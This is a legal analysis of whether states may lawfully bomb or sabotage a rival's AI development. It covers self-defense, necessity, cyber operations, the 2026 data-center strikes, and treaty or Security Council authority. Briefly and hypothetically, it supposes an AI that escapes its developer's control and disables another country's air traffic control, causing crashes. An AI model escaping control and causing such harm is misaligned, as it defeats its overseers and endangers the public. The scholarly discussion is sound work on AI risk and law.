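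Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as security officials recognize the danger. They may be right, but a new norm among security officials would not be enough to change the law. Other states would have to accept a legal right to strike, and America's closest allies were unwilling to call even the 2026 attack on Iran lawful. A government could instead try to revive the old right of self-preservation, but it would be asking for a different rule.

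### If State B loses control of its AI

B might also build a system it cannot control. Scher and colleagues consider this the greatest danger. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

This possibility strengthens A's moral case, because B could cause harm even with good intentions. But it weakens the legal case, since self-defense requires an armed attack and no one is planning one. If B ran a nuclear reactor so carelessly that fallout might drift across the border, A could demand changes or go to the Security Council, but it could not bomb the reactor in self-defense.

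The law is less clear once an uncontrolled system is already doing harm. Suppose B's AI escapes and disables A's air traffic control, and aircraft crash. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether a state violates the ban on force when its AI does something that nobody intended, such as sending a drone after the wrong person in the wrong country. Scholars have paid little attention to this question, because a government that fires a conventional weapon usually means to. If only the effects count, B has used force against A, and the crashes may be grave enough to be an armed attack. B has not used force if the ban requires intention. To argue that it does, B's lawyers could cite *Oil Platforms*, in which the International Court of Justice gave weight to the lack of proof that anyone had aimed at American ships.

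Even if intention is unnecessary, A would have to show that B's system was about to cause such harm. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe at some unknown date is not evidence of an imminent attack, though it is a strong reason for regulation and diplomacy.

A could instead plead a state of necessity, the excuse Hungary tried in the Danube dam case. Necessity suits an accident better than self-defense does, because it does not require an attacker. But under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and the ban on aggression is one. Some lawyers argue that a very limited use of force might fall outside that exclusion, but destroying a major data center would be hard to describe as very limited.

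If B has really lost control, A's most promising legal basis is B's consent. B's government would be in danger too and might welcome help in destroying the system.

### When a private company builds the system

Companies lead AI development in the United States, so a foreign government might fear a company more than the state where it is based. The government might then argue that the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the company.

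The unwilling or unable test was not designed for a preventive strike on a foreign AI project. Terranova describes it as applying where a group "has undertaken an armed attack", and governments that take a wider view still require an imminent one. Training a model is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one, and the test does not replace that requirement. A host government that lets a lawful business operate also differs from one that shelters terrorists.

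If B's military bought the system and used it to attack, the attack would be B's, and A would not need the test. Before then, A might assume that the company and the government are working together. Patell and Guest mention Chinese military researchers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Such a belief might lead a government to strike, but it would not prove the company was acting for the state.

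Terranova is concerned about armed groups that use AI weapons and operate from poor countries, which may lack the means to stop them. She would remove "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test so that these countries do not lose their protection for lack of resources. That change would help a rich country with a leading AI company much less, because its rivals would accuse it of being unwilling.

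### Sabotage below the level of force

A missile strike on a data center is plainly a use of force, but some cyber operations are not. A state that uses only those operations does not have to show that an attack is imminent.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, considered whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data that China uses to develop AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a 2024 summary of their research, they rule out self-defense because China's AI development is "extremely unlikely to meet the threshold of an imminent armed attack". They also conclude that in most cases it is not unlawful intervention in American affairs. A state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal steps short of force, only in response to an unlawful act, so the United States could not use them against Chinese research that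 breaks no rule.

Corn and Jensen still think the law leaves room for some sabotage, though they do not recommend it. In their view, corrupting data would probably not be a use of force, but it might violate the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters that each state may decide for itself. Whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended result, so the operation could be unlawful if the United States wanted to dictate what China does. That is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want the threat of sabotage to make rivals give up their bids for dominance.

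Buchan sets a lower threshold for force than Corn and Jensen do. He writes that a cyber operation can be force if it impairs computer systems or changes or deletes data, even without physical damage, and that a growing number of states accept this when the effects resemble those of a conventional attack. If A erased B's nearly finished system, B would lose an extremely expensive project, but there would be no physical damage or injuries. Buchan's approach could make that a use of force, whereas Corn and Jensen expect most disruptive cyber operations to fall short of it.

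State practice does not settle the disagreement. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. States also disagree about sovereignty. France and Germany hold that a cyber operation can violate it without amounting to force or coercion, while Britain denies that any such separate rule exists.

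Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to escalate gradually, starting with milder forms of interference. Some of those early steps may be lawful. Once a government uses force, it needs the justification that A lacks.

### The data centers bombed in 2026

States have already bombed data centers, but during a war and for reasons other than stopping an AI project. On March 3, 2026, reports emerged that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that Iran had damaged another in Bahrain. Two days later, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* describes the Iranian strikes as probably the first direct military attack on one of the large American cloud companies.

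Moffet and Travers assess these strikes under the laws of war. A data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Iran claimed that the Gulf centers supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. Moffet and Travers found no public evidence of this and think the attacks on those centers were likely war crimes. They had too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran. They warn that any strike on a data center may be indiscriminate, because the same building can store data for an army and for hospitals.

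The 2026 strikes are therefore not precedents for stopping an AI project in peacetime, but they raise another difficulty for A. Even if A had a right to use force, it would have to show that B's data center was a military target. A contract to host future military AI might be enough, but the mere possibility that B's army would someday use a commercial system probably would not be.

### Treaty consent and Security Council authority

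A treaty could make some strikes lawful, because a state may consent to force on its own territory. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. If B had joined, A could rely on B's signature as consent. But lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier covers a strike that the government opposes at the time. The draft makes that question harder because any member may act on "credible evidence", and each action is formally reviewed only afterward.

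The draft permits strikes on countries that have withdrawn and on countries that never joined and so have not consented to anything. These strikes have to be justified under Article 51, which the draft stretches a long way. A member could act against a state that "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence. That wording requires imminent research rather than an imminent attack. The members could not expand their right of self-defense against outsiders in this way, because obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties.

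Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII of the Charter, Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. The last three show that states sometimes use sabotage or force against dangerous technology, but only the Security Council's powers provide a clear legal basis for doing so.

A treaty would help A less, but more reliably. If B had promised in it not to build superintelligence and then tried to, B would be breaking international law. A could respond with countermeasures, possibly including cyber operations that fell short of force.

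Security Council authorization would make the strike lawful. The Council does not need to find that an attack is imminent, so it could authorize force to stop a bid for dominance or a system that B might lose control of. It could also order inspections first. But Scher and colleagues identify the United States and China as the centers of most frontier AI development, and each can veto any resolution, including one authorizing force against itself.
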